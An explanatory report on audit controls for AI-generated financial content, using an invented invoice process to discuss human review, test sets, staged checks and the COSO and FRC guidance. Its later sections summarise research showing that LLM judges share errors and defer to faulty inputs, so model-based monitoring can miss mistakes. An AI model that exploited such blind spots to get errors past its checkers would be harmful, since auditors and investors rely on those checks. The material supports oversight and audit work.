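# Output validation and human review as audit controls over AI-generated content

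## Why AI output needs its own audit controls

An internal control is a procedure a company uses to keep its records accurate and its money safe. For example, a manager approves a payment before the bank sends it, a clerk compares the ledger with the bank statement at month-end, or a program rejects any invoice that has no purchase order. Auditors test whether these controls work because nobody could recheck every transaction of a large company by hand.

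Companies now hand parts of their financial reporting to generative AI, software that produces text, figures or code from patterns in its training data. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) lists uses already running, including tools that draft accounting memos from contracts and agents that audit every employee expense report, where people used to check small samples. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in December 2026 that companies still apply AI mainly to accounting research and document review, though some have moved it into closing the books, consolidation and internal control, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026). BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* counts an AI system as part of a company's control environment once it maps accounts, posts to the ledger or reconciles balances.

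No standard lists the controls that auditors will accept over AI output, but five approaches recur: human review, testing on cases with known answers, comparison with a second model's output, monitoring for anomalies, and validation by an outside party. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) includes all five. It was published in February 2026 by COSO, a US body best known for its internal control framework. The SEC has not gone further. One of its deputy chief accountants said in June 2026 that the pace of change made it hard to write anything prescriptive (Ho, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the December statement to the chief accountant. According to Sabah,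 that statement left existing law and control frameworks in place and kept responsibility with management rather than software vendors.

### What auditors test

In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month averaging $1,000 each, for a total of $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. An AI system built on an outside vendor's model processes each invoice in four steps. First, it extracts the supplier, date, amount and tax. Second, it codes the invoice by choosing a ledger account. Third, it matches the invoice to the purchase order and the record of goods received. Fourth, it posts the invoice to the general ledger as a cost and a debt to the supplier.

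The controls around this process are part of the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the procedures that give reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable and follow the accounting rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that misstatements can come from mathematical errors, misapplied accounting rules or fraud. In the invoice process, examples of these would be a misread amount, a new machine coded as a repair, and a bill from a supplier that does not exist.

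Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, and auditors look only for material errors, meaning those large or important enough to influence an investor who reads the statements. Suppose that materiality for the invented company is $1.5 million a year. One lost invoice is far below that. But if the AI system gets 2% of invoices wrong, that is 200 invoices worth $200,000 a month. If each error misstates an account by the full value of the invoice, always in the same direction, and nobody corrects any of them, the misstatement reaches $2.4 million by the end of the year. An error rate that sounds small can therefore become material through volume alone, although the $2.4 million is only a rough estimate, because real errors partly cancel out and a misplaced decimal point can misstate an account by more than the invoice is worth.

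A control can fail in design or in operation, and auditors test for each separately. For US listed companies, the rules are in *AS 2201*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates those companies' auditors. To test design, the auditor determines whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor determines whether it actually ran that way. If a company sends only invoices above $50,000 to a manager, but nearly all its spending is on smaller ones, the review has a deficiency in design because errors can get through even when everyone follows the rule. If the threshold is sensible but the manager approves invoices without opening the documents, the deficiency is in operation. O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related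 Matters Identified in an Audit* adds that a control also fails in operation when the person performing it lacks the competence to do so, which matters for AI.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily yield, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. For the matching step, an auditor could ask a clerk how she checks the AI's matches, watch her do it, read the log she signed, or redo the match from the invoice and purchase order. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

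IT general controls govern the systems that other controls depend on. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the four traditional areas: user access, program change, computer operations and program development. A conventional program that rejects duplicate invoice numbers will treat the same duplicate the same way in March and in November, provided nobody has altered it. An auditor who has seen it work, and who has evidence that nobody could change it unnoticed, therefore needs little more. The PCAOB accordingly expects an automated control to carry lower risk than one that depends on an individual, if the relevant IT general controls are effective. With a clerk's review, the auditor has to sample the work across the period, because people tire, leave and cut corners.

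### What generative AI changes

Generative AI can handle the same volume of work as a conventional program, but its output varies somewhat as a clerk's does. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and commonly draws among them, so the same invoice can receive one account code today and another tomorrow. Emett and colleagues contrast this with robotic process automation, older office software in which a bot follows fixed rules. One successful test of a fixed rule is good evidence that the next thousand runs will also be correct. A probabilistic system can pass the same test and still fail on a later run, so it is more useful to measure how often its output is correct. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise concludes that both auditors and management must move from assurance at a single point in time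 to continuous monitoring.

Variation in AI output is harder to manage because wrong answers can look right. When older scanning software could not read a total, it often returned a garbled string, which a simple format check would stop. A generative model can return a well-formed total that appears nowhere on the invoice. COSO's guidance gives the example of a procurement team that used AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts. When a supplier introduced a template with unfamiliar phrasing, the system recorded "no discount", a valid entry that would pass any format or range check. *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, from Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance chiefs and controllers, notes that such errors are hard to detect without deliberate validation. People may also check this kind of output less carefully.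 In Pathmanathan's *Companies need to govern AI risks as adoption outpaces oversight*, Ong Wei Han of the Institute of Internal Auditors in Singapore observes that outputs which appear structured and consistent receive less independent challenge. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that human review may be weakest for the errors that format checks cannot catch.

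The model can also change, because the invented company rents it from a vendor that can replace or retune it. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to extract termination clauses from contracts until a vendor's update to its text-recognition software degraded the results. Quarterly monitoring flagged the drop, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. But up to three months of bad output can build up between quarterly checks, which for the invoice company would mean as many as 30,000 invoices.

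Accuracy can also fall when the software has not changed. Another of COSO's cases concerns accruals, which are costs that a company records before the bill arrives. An AI process accrued expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. The accounting team caught the omission in its month-end comparison of figures, but the close took longer and required an adjustment the following month. Emett and colleagues name no company in either case, so both illustrate how such failures happen but are not evidence of how often they do.

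IT general controls still apply to AI. In BDO's view, the four areas stay the same but cover more components: the model, the data pipelines that feed it, the orchestration software that routes work to it, and any agents that act on other systems. The instructions given to a model (its prompt) need change control as much as program code does. These controls govern who may change a system and how, but they cannot show that its answers are right. The invented company could have a flawless record of every change to its model and prompts and still post 200 wrong invoices a month. It also cannot confirm the answers by reading the model's logic line by line because, as FEI points out, even the people responsible for a system may be unable to inspect what drives an output, so the company has to check the outputs themselves.

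Auditors have long dealt with clerks' mistakes, and under the PCAOB's standard a control can be effective even with some deviations. Variability alone therefore does not disqualify an AI system. But an AI system's errors can spread further than a clerk's. A careless clerk affects only the invoices she handles, whereas one bad prompt or update can affect all 10,000 invoices in the same month and can skew them all in the same direction.

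### COSO's guidance and its standing

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private initiative that dates from 1985. Its sponsors are five US-based professional associations, which represent accounting academics, certified public accountants, financial executives, management accountants and internal auditors. Its 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* has five components and 17 principles, and according to Deloitte it is the framework companies most often use to evaluate their ICFR. Auditors of those companies use it too, because the PCAOB has them judge a company's controls by the same recognised framework that management chose.

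The 2026 text does not have that force. COSO (2026) commissioned it, released it on 23 February and named external auditors among its intended readers. Three accounting professors, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote it. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) states that the text is guidance on applying the 2013 framework, not a formally issued framework or an update to the old one, and that it does not contain a complete set of risks or controls. COSO's disclaimer is similar and warns that regulators may take a different view. The text itself claims somewhat more, offering "minimum control expectations" for eight types of AI use, from data extraction to forecasting, but the appendix that contains them describes its examples as illustrative. A company would be unwise to treat that appendix as a safe harbour, and an auditor would struggle to treat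 a missing item as a breach.

Its central rule is that controls should treat AI outputs as "claims requiring validation, rather than as facts to accept by default", because the outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong without any sign of doubt. When the invoice system codes a bill to building repairs, the code is a claim about what the company bought, and it needs support from another source, such as the purchase order or the supplier's contract. Emett and colleagues want human corroboration in proportion to the risk, considering the effect of an error, how fast harm could spread and how hard it would be to notice.

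They suggest first asking whether generative AI is the right tool. A fixed rule, for example, will compare an invoice number with a purchase order number more reliably than a language model.

The guidance also argues that AI can help to govern AI, for instance when several independent models check each other's output. This is in slight tension with the central rule, because a second model's verdict is also a probabilistic output and therefore another claim. The guidance addresses this by requiring the company to implement the check properly, but it doesn't specify what that involves.

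### The five approaches

The approaches differ in what they examine and when. The last column applies each to the invented invoice company.

| Approach | What the company does | In the invoice process |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person checks outputs, anywhere from redoing all of them to sampling the exceptions | A clerk compares the AI's match with the purchase order before posting |
| Performance testing | It runs the system on cases with known right answers, including unusual ones | Old invoices with agreed account codes go through the system again |
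| Comparison of models | It runs a second, independent model or a fixed algorithm on the same input | A second model codes each invoice, and a clerk settles disagreements |
| Analytic monitoring | It watches outputs for anomalies and drift, with alarm levels set by risk | An alert follows when postings to one account double in a week |
| Third-party validation | It has an independent party review or certify the model and its outputs | An outside firm tests the vendor's model on invoices |

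These controls are not interchangeable. A clerk or a second model can stop a particular wrong invoice before it reaches the ledger. A test on old invoices measures accuracy but corrects nothing in the current month. Monitoring detects a shift in the pattern, usually after some damage has been done, and tends to miss errors that have occurred at a steady rate from the start. Emett and colleagues therefore leave each company to choose a combination based on the risks, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the system and the other controls already in place. KPMG cautions that the material AI systems generate about themselves, such as confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs, also needs validation, and that the methods for testing it are still evolving.

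The list predates COSO's text. Amie Thuener, corporate controller of Alphabet, presented the same five approaches at a conference in December 2025, according to KPMG, and COSO's text credits "recent discussions across the assurance and risk management community" without naming anybody. In June 2026 FEI (2026) announced its own framework for AI in financial reporting, written by controllers and chief accounting officers of large companies with some academic input. It includes the first four approaches but leaves out third-party validation, which therefore has less support.

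The agreement should not be given too much weight, because FEI is one of COSO's five sponsors and the people involved are largely finance chiefs of big companies and their advisers. It is decent evidence of what such companies find workable, but it doesn't show how many errors each approach finds. COSO's guidance reports no measured catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a check detects) for any of them.

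### When a company relies on AI

In COSO's scheme, how much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Reliance here means that management depends on an AI system's outputs as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or operates effectively. For example, management relies on AI when the system matches journal entries (the individual records in a ledger) to their supporting documents and management approves the posting from the AI output alone. There is no reliance when the AI only suggests matches and the control owner (the employee answerable for the control) re-performs the match "on all or a sample of items" and documents the review.

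When there is reliance, Emett and colleagues expect the evidence that any ICFR control would need: a record of the prompt, configuration and model version; a clear rationale for sampling; a trail showing how the company resolved exceptions; and enough retained evidence to support the control's design and operation. They say expectations "may be proportionately lower" when there is no reliance.

The words "or a sample" in COSO's example seem to conflict with its definition. Suppose the control owner at the invoice company re-performs 100 matches, picked at random from the month's 10,000, and nobody looks at the other 9,900. If 2% of all matches are wrong, the sample will contain two of the 200 errors on average. After the owner corrects those, 198 remain in the ledger, affecting about $198,000 of invoices. This counts as non-reliance under COSO's example, but under its definition management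 seems to depend on the AI for the 9,900 unchecked matches.

The example has some merit. A sample that a person has redone is evidence independent of the AI, and auditors routinely draw conclusions about whole populations from samples. If the 100 items contain no errors, management has learned something about the rest. But the result is an estimate of how often the AI errs, so the sample tests the AI's reliability. A company needs that test because it intends to rely on the AI for everything outside the sample. Full re-performance is a different control because a person redoes the work behind every match.

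The evidence rules make the problem worse. They list a clear sampling rationale among the requirements for reliance, yet in the non-reliance example the sample may be the only check on the process. The text sets no minimum sample size, so on a literal reading, a company could redo a handful of matches, declare non-reliance and qualify for the lighter documentation requirements for all 10,000.

BDO's restatement of the definition closes part of this gap. It says reliance means that management depends on AI outputs in performing a control "without sufficiently re-performing or independently validating the underlying activity". In its example of non-reliance, the control owner re-performs the match, and BDO doesn't mention sampling. A token sample would clearly not be sufficient, though BDO gives no number either. BDO presents this as COSO's definition, but it is stricter on sampling and looser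 on what counts as validation. Suppose the invoice company had a second model independently validate every match, and management approved on that basis. Under COSO's wording this would still be reliance, because the evidence consists of AI output, but under BDO's the company could argue that the validation meant it was not relying on AI.

KPMG calls AI reliance an emerging topic, so neither wording is likely to be final. In the meantime, labeling each match separately is sounder. The 100 matches that a person redid would be labeled non-reliance, and the 9,900 that nobody redid would be labeled reliance, which calls for the fuller evidence.

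The definition also covers less of the invoice process than it may seem to. Matching an invoice to its purchase order is a control, but extracting, coding and posting are ordinary processing, and an AI system can get them wrong even when no one has relied on it as evidence for a control. FEI allows for both AI embedded in a process and AI relied upon as a control. At the invented company, one system does both jobs. It produces the record and then checks it, so an amount misread in the first step can be treated as correct in the third.

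## Checking output at each stage of a workflow

An invoice appears in the general ledger as a single line with a supplier, an account and an amount. A reviewer who sees "building repairs, $1,000" cannot tell whether the amount matches the invoice, whether the AI skipped a second page, or whether the job was a repair. To find out, she has to go back to the documents and redo the earlier steps. A single check at the end is therefore either weak or almost as much work as the process itself.

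The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), sorts the errors she would be looking for into five kinds. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) addresses audit firms that build their own AI tools, but the categories fit a company's tools just as well:

- **Hallucination:** the model makes something up, such as a discount that the supplier never offered.
- **Omission:** it leaves out something that belongs in the output, such as the charges on page two.
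- **Distortion:** it changes the meaning or emphasis, so that a disputed charge looks like an agreed one.
- **Faulty reasoning:** it draws a conclusion that the facts don't support, for example that a new machine is a repair because a repair shop sold it.
- **Inconsistency:** it contradicts itself or its earlier output for no reason, as when the same monthly cleaning bill goes to two different accounts.

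Any of these can end up as a plausible line in the ledger.

Errors can also grow when several components work in sequence. The FRC describes three ways this happens. In amplification, a small error gets bigger. For example, the AI might misread a supplier's name, look up the wrong supplier's contract, and take both the account and the tax treatment from it. In information distortion, meaning drifts over several steps even though each step works as intended. "Half delivered, balance in dispute" might become "part delivered" in one summary and "delivered" in the next. In an interface failure, two components interpret the same data differently, as when one writes 1.200 for twelve hundred and the next reads it as 1.2.

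The FRC suggests putting review points between steps, so that the company doesn't discover an error late and have to rerun the whole workflow. It also suggests removing unnecessary steps, because each one is another opportunity for error. These suggestions can conflict, since splitting a task to allow more checks also adds steps that can go wrong. Splitting probably helps only if the company can check each new step's output against something the step didn't produce. A final check is still useful, because the output of every step can be acceptable without the final result being what the user asked for.

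In COSO's guidance, Emett and colleagues sort AI uses into eight capability types, each with its own risks and controls. A company can check five of them stage by stage: extracting data, transforming it, processing and matching transactions, making judgements and forecasts, and summarising information. The other three, which also need checks, are AI agents that coordinate and route work, AI that monitors for anomalies, and chat assistants. In one of the guidance's examples, an internal audit system sent control-testing papers to a junior employee because an expertise tag was wrong. The process owner then added a second check before the system routes high-risk papers.

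### Extraction

An extraction system turns a document, such as a PDF, a scan or an email, into a set of fields. The simplest check compares those fields with a schema, which is a list of the fields every record must have, with their formats and allowed values. An invoice record might pass if the date exists, the currency is on an approved list, and the net amount plus tax equals the total. If an invoice shows $1,000 net, $80 tax and a total of $1,080, but the AI reads the total as $1,030, the amounts don't add up and the record doesn't move to the next stage.

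A schema check doesn't compare the output with the source document, so the company also needs a check that does. In the FRC's worked example on reviewing contracts, the tool splits each contract into passages with fixed identifiers, and the model has to cite the source passage for each item it extracts. A person or a program can then look up the passage and confirm that the item is there. The FRC reasons that a model is less likely to invent something when it has to cite a source for it, but gives no measurements to support this.

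Some errors pass both checks. The AI might copy a real number from the wrong place, such as last month's balance instead of this month's charge. Or the scanning software might misread a 3 as an 8 before the text reaches the AI. A check that searches the scanner's text instead of the page image will then find the 8 and pass it.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because an empty field is often a valid answer. Many contracts have no clause allowing termination for convenience, so a record without one looks normal. Emett and colleagues also report that the legal team's clause extractor, which got worse after a vendor's update, was highly accurate on clean PDFs but far less accurate on scanned faxes. The team added a step to identify the type of document, sent low-confidence faxes to a person, and required reviewers to confirm extractions before anyone based a legal decision on them. But a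 reviewer who confirms the clauses the tool found will not discover one it missed unless she also searches the contract.

A partial remedy that takes less work is to look for unexpected gaps. If 40 contracts on the same template have a termination clause and the 41st doesn't, someone should check that contract. New templates have no earlier contracts to compare against, so the procurement team that lost its supplier discounts began to flag every new template automatically. It also set aside a day each quarter to recheck extraction across all active suppliers.

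### Transformation and coding

Transformation puts the extracted data into the form the ledger needs, for example by converting currencies or merging files from different sources. The main check at this stage is to reconcile totals before and after. If 10,000 invoices worth $10 million go in, 10,000 invoices worth $10 million should come out. The totals will not match if the system loses a record or loads a file twice.

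Whether the reconciliation catches missing data depends on where the company takes the first total. Emett and colleagues describe a global operations team that used AI to combine logistics data from several carriers. One carrier changed the layout of its data, and its fuel surcharges dropped out of the cost reports. Suppose the carrier billed $500,000, including $40,000 of surcharges (the guidance gives no amounts). Comparing the report total with the carrier's bill would reveal the missing $40,000. But if the company adds up only the fields its system recognises, the check will pass because the total is $460,000 both before and after processing.

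The team added a nightly routine that compares the expected fields with those received and alerts the owner if any are missing. This would catch the same failure next time, but not a field whose meaning changes while its name stays the same, such as a surcharge that the carrier now states per shipment rather than per week.

Reconciling totals also doesn't check account codes. If the AI puts 200 invoices in the wrong accounts, the ledger still adds up to $10 million. To check coding, the company has to compare each invoice's code with the account on the purchase order, the account it used for that supplier before, or a fixed rule such as "no equipment above $5,000 goes to repairs". An invoice passes if there is no conflict. This check tends to miss errors on new suppliers and unusual purchases, which have no history to compare with, and errors that repeat old mistakes in the history. The check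 on coding is therefore likely to be weaker than the check on extraction.

### Transaction matching

An invoice must have the same supplier and item as its purchase order and the record of goods received. The quantity and price must agree within a tolerance, because small differences in freight or rounding are normal. With a tolerance of 2%, an invoice for $1,015 against an order for $1,000 passes. Emett and colleagues want a company to validate the thresholds for automatic posting, but they don't suggest any numbers.

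Tolerances are applied to each invoice separately, which can hide a pattern. If every supplier billed 1.5% too much, every invoice would pass, and the overbilling would come to about $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, which is more than the company's materiality of $1.5 million. A simple additional check is to add up all the differences that passed. Honest rounding should roughly cancel out, so a large sum in one direction needs explaining.

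The company also has to check for duplicate invoices, usually by searching for the same supplier, invoice number and amount. This search fails if the AI misreads a zero as the letter O in one copy, or if the supplier has two records in the system. In another of the guidance's examples, a tool for finding duplicate supplier records missed them when new suppliers' records had a local currency format. Its owner fixed this by adding a step to standardise the currency fields first.

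Even a perfect match shows only that three records agree. If the purchase order has the wrong price, or an employee records goods that never arrived, the invoice still passes. The AI may also match an invoice to the wrong order if the same supplier has two for the same amount. A person who periodically re-performs the matching can find some of these errors.

Matching can also produce false alarms. At a shared services centre described in the guidance, a wrong currency setting caused the system to flag many valid matches as exceptions during month-end, and the close took two days longer. The ledger was no less accurate, but false alarms leave people less time to review real exceptions.

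### Judgement and forecasts

When a company makes a forecast, it cannot yet compare it with the actual outcome, but it can check where the inputs came from and how well the method has worked in the past. Citations let a reviewer trace each figure or claim to a document. A backtest runs the method on earlier periods and compares the results with what happened.

One common measure is the mean absolute percentage error, which averages the size of the errors. If a system forecast cash receipts of $9.5 million, $11 million and $10 million for three months, and the actual figure was $10 million each time, the errors are 5%, 10% and 0%, for an average of 5%. The method passes if the average is within the limit the company set in advance. Because the measure ignores the direction of the errors, the company should also check whether the forecasts are usually too high or too low.

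Another problem with backtests that use language models is that the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data. He, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* by testing models only on financial documents that appeared after the models' training data ended. A company can likewise backtest on the most recent months.

A process that passes a backtest can still fail when circumstances change. The accrual process that stopped recording a supplier's monthly cost when billing became quarterly would have passed a backtest on any earlier period. The accounting team later added alerts for changes in billing patterns. Similarly, a citation doesn't show whether its source is current. Emett and colleagues describe a finance team whose AI modelled cash flow using outdated payment terms from an old customer contract. A citation would have led the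 reviewer to a real contract with those exact terms. The team now requires its models to take payment terms from a current, vetted repository. Reviewers who check citations can also miss faulty reasoning, because a citation supports a fact, not the conclusion the model draws from it.

### Summaries

When the AI summarizes a set of long documents, citation checks work much as they do in extraction. They are good at finding invented claims but cannot find omissions, because a missing fact has no citation to check.

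Two further checks can detect missing information. A coverage check compares the sources a summary used with those it should have used, and a freshness check compares each source's date with how often the source should change. A case in COSO's guidance shows why a company needs both. A marketing team used AI to summarise competitors' product launches from several data feeds. When a vendor changed its interface, one feed stopped updating, and the AI kept producing summaries that omitted a major competitor's new product. A coverage check alone could have missed the problem, because the outdated feed could still have counted as a source. The team added automated freshness checks, backup feeds and human review.

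A summary can pass all these checks and still mislead, for example by giving more space to an office move than to a lawsuit. In the FRC's worked example, an imaginary audit firm uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes. The tool summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the meetings, and then combines the results, with citations throughout. The summary directs the auditor's attention, but she still has to read the minutes herself to confirm that it is complete and accurate. The firm considers whether a more complex system could make this unnecessary, but decides that it is too uncertain whether current models would be consistent enough.

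### How errors add up in the invoice process

So far the invented invoice company has had a single error rate of 2%. Suppose it now measures each stage and finds that the AI gets 1% of extractions wrong, 2% of account codes and 1% of matches, while posting adds no errors. An invoice is correct only if all three stages are correct, so about 96.05% of invoices (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99) are correct and 3.95% are wrong.

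Now suppose the company adds a check after each stage and corrects everything that the checks catch.

| Stage | Wrong before the check | Check catches | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Coding | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Matching | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Whole process | 3.95% (395 invoices a month) | | 1.3% (130 invoices a month) |

The last figure comes from the same multiplication (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.998 ≈ 98.7%). The checks remove two-thirds of the errors, but that may not be enough. On the same rough assumptions as the earlier $2.4 million estimate, the remaining 130 errors a month come to about $1.56 million a year, slightly above the materiality threshold, compared with about $4.7 million without the checks.

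Most of the remaining errors come from coding. Raising the catch rate there from 50% to 60% would remove another 20 errors a month, while a perfect extraction check would remove only 10. A company that wants to spend more on checking should start at the stage where the most errors get through, which isn't necessarily where checks are easiest to build.

A single check at the end would have to catch 67% of all wrong invoices to do equally well. A reviewer could reach that rate, but she would need the original invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's history for each entry, so she would be making the same comparisons at a later stage.

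The calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent, meaning that a mistake in extraction does not make a mistake in coding more or less likely. This assumption has only a limited effect on the total before checks. The share of invoices with errors must lie between 2%, if the same invoices go wrong at every stage, and 4%, if no invoice goes wrong more than once.

A second assumption, that each check catches its usual share of errors whatever their cause, matters much more. The catch rates are averages, and errors with a common cause can get past a check all at once. Suppose a supplier that sends 500 invoices a month redesigns its template. The AI misreads all 500 in the same way, and the check passes them because each misreading is well formed. The company then has more than 600 wrong invoices that month instead of 130. A check also loses value when it uses the same faulty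 data as the step it is checking.

The calculation may also be off in the other direction, because it includes only one chance to catch each error. A later stage may catch some errors that an earlier check missed. For example, a purchase order can expose a wrong amount that got past the extraction check.

### Checking by a second model

When no fixed rule can check an output, as with many account codes, a company can have a second model check it. The second model can do the task again without seeing the first answer, after which a program compares the results and a person settles any disagreements. Alternatively, the second model can see the first answer and judge whether it is correct, a method researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", after large language models.

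Either way, the check works only if the second model gets right what the first got wrong. The FRC is fairly optimistic about this, arguing that different models have different capabilities and biases, and that even the same model can review its own work meaningfully if the prompt gives it different priorities. The FRC cites no measurements, though, and research since 2025 suggests more caution.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two wrong models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. They agreed 60% of the time. On the larger one, run by HuggingFace, they agreed 42% of the time,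 against 12.7% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known answer. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. At an error rate of about 8%, when one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

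These figures give an idea of how many errors a second model might catch at the invoice company. The first model miscodes 200 invoices a month. Suppose the second model is equally accurate and also miscodes 120 of those 200. If it chooses the same wrong account as the first model for 60% of the 120, the comparison misses 72 errors and catches the other 128, a catch rate of 64%. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on only about 4 of the 200, and the catch rate would be at least 98%.

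Both 60% figures come from tasks that have little to do with invoices, so 64% is an illustration, not a forecast. It would still be better than the 50% in the table. Replacing the coding check with this one would leave about 102 wrong invoices a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is below materiality. But a clerk would also have to review about 208 disagreements a month, including 80 where the first model was right and 48 where both suggestions were wrong.

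### Adding more models

If one additional model helps, a larger panel might seem to help more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items for which 100 people had each given an answer. Kohli treated the majority answer as correct and then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

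effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. The most worrying result for a company that relies on agreement is the error rate of unanimous verdicts. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because people disagree about many of the items. But the judges' errors were also highly correlated in a test with fixed correct answers, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the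 correlation.

Other tests found similar numbers. Hossain and colleagues also built a panel of ten judges by using two styles of prompt with each of five smaller models with openly available weights. The panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so it is unclear whether panels in general beat their best judge.

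The studies disagree somewhat on whether it helps to buy the second model from a different vendor. *SynthAVE* suggests that it does, since errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among the leading models, where the correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading and weaker models was only 0.07, but combining them did not always improve the verdict. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Choosing a different vendor is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the models' errors are independent.

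None of these tests involved finding errors in accounts, but a study by He and colleagues comes closer. They planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, and asked models to find them. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, caught 79% of general errors such as impossible dates, 52% of errors in financial terms and rules, and 57% of reasoning errors such as a growth rate that contradicts a table. However, only 28–43% of what it flagged was a correctly identified error. Human reviewers caught fewer errors, 44–61% depending on the type, but more than 80% of their flags were correct.

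These rates are weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-4o is an old model. GPT-4o also wrote and screened the planted errors before experts checked them, which may have made the errors easier for it to recognise. The decline in performance on longer documents is more likely to carry over to newer models. A score combining catch rate and false alarms fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to about 50,000 words. If newer models show even part of this decline, they will check a single stage or passage better than a whole file at the end.

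### What the checking model sees

Two models can also share an error because they share an input. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with 48 internet standards that newer versions had replaced. Four models judged answers that cited the old versions. They could read the title, date and summary of both the old and new documents, and in some runs also a line from a register of replacements. When the register was correct, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

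The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of these 24 when working from the documents alone, but it caught only 1 when it also had the faulty register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. When warned that the register was incomplete, the three larger models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but also raised some false alarms. The effect is large, but this is one test on one collection of technical documents.

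This suggests that the invoice company's second model should work from the original invoice and purchase order, not from the fields the first model extracted. Adding the originals alongside those fields may not be enough, because the four judges had the documents and still followed the register. It is safer to leave out the first model's output and any supplier list that might be incomplete, or at least to label them as unverified.

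The company also has to find out how good its checking model is. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on financial uses of language models, recommends comparing a model judge's scores with examples that people have rated, and having experts recheck them periodically when the stakes are high. Kim and colleagues found in their data that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. If the model doing the work is weaker than the checking model, an accuracy figure that comes only from the checking model is therefore likely to be too high.

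## Measuring accuracy with test sets and samples

Every error rate and catch rate in the invoice example so far is invented, and a real company has to measure its own. Before the system goes live, the company can run it on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. Afterwards, it can draw a random sample of the output and have people compare it with the documents. A company needs both. The test set shows whether the system can handle cases known to be difficult, but it contains more of them than the normal mail does, so its error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in the ledger. The random sample shows how often the system is wrong in ordinary use, but a sample of 300 invoices may not include a single handwritten one.

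### Building a test set

Last year's ledger is the easiest source of known answers because every invoice in it already has an account code, but some of those codes are wrong, and a model that repeats the mistakes will score well. Having two accountants code each test invoice separately and then settle their disagreements is safer. If they cannot agree, the right answer may be to send the invoice to a person, and a good test set contains some cases like this. In the FRC's worked example on contract review, the testers include deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool escalates them.

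The FRC suggests four kinds of test case. For the invoice company, the default cases would be ordinary bills from regular suppliers. Edge cases might be credit notes, handwritten bills and invoices in two currencies. Diverse cases would cover many suppliers and layouts, because it is hard to predict where an opaque model will do badly. The fourth kind would target known weaknesses, such as returning a definite figure when the total is blurred.

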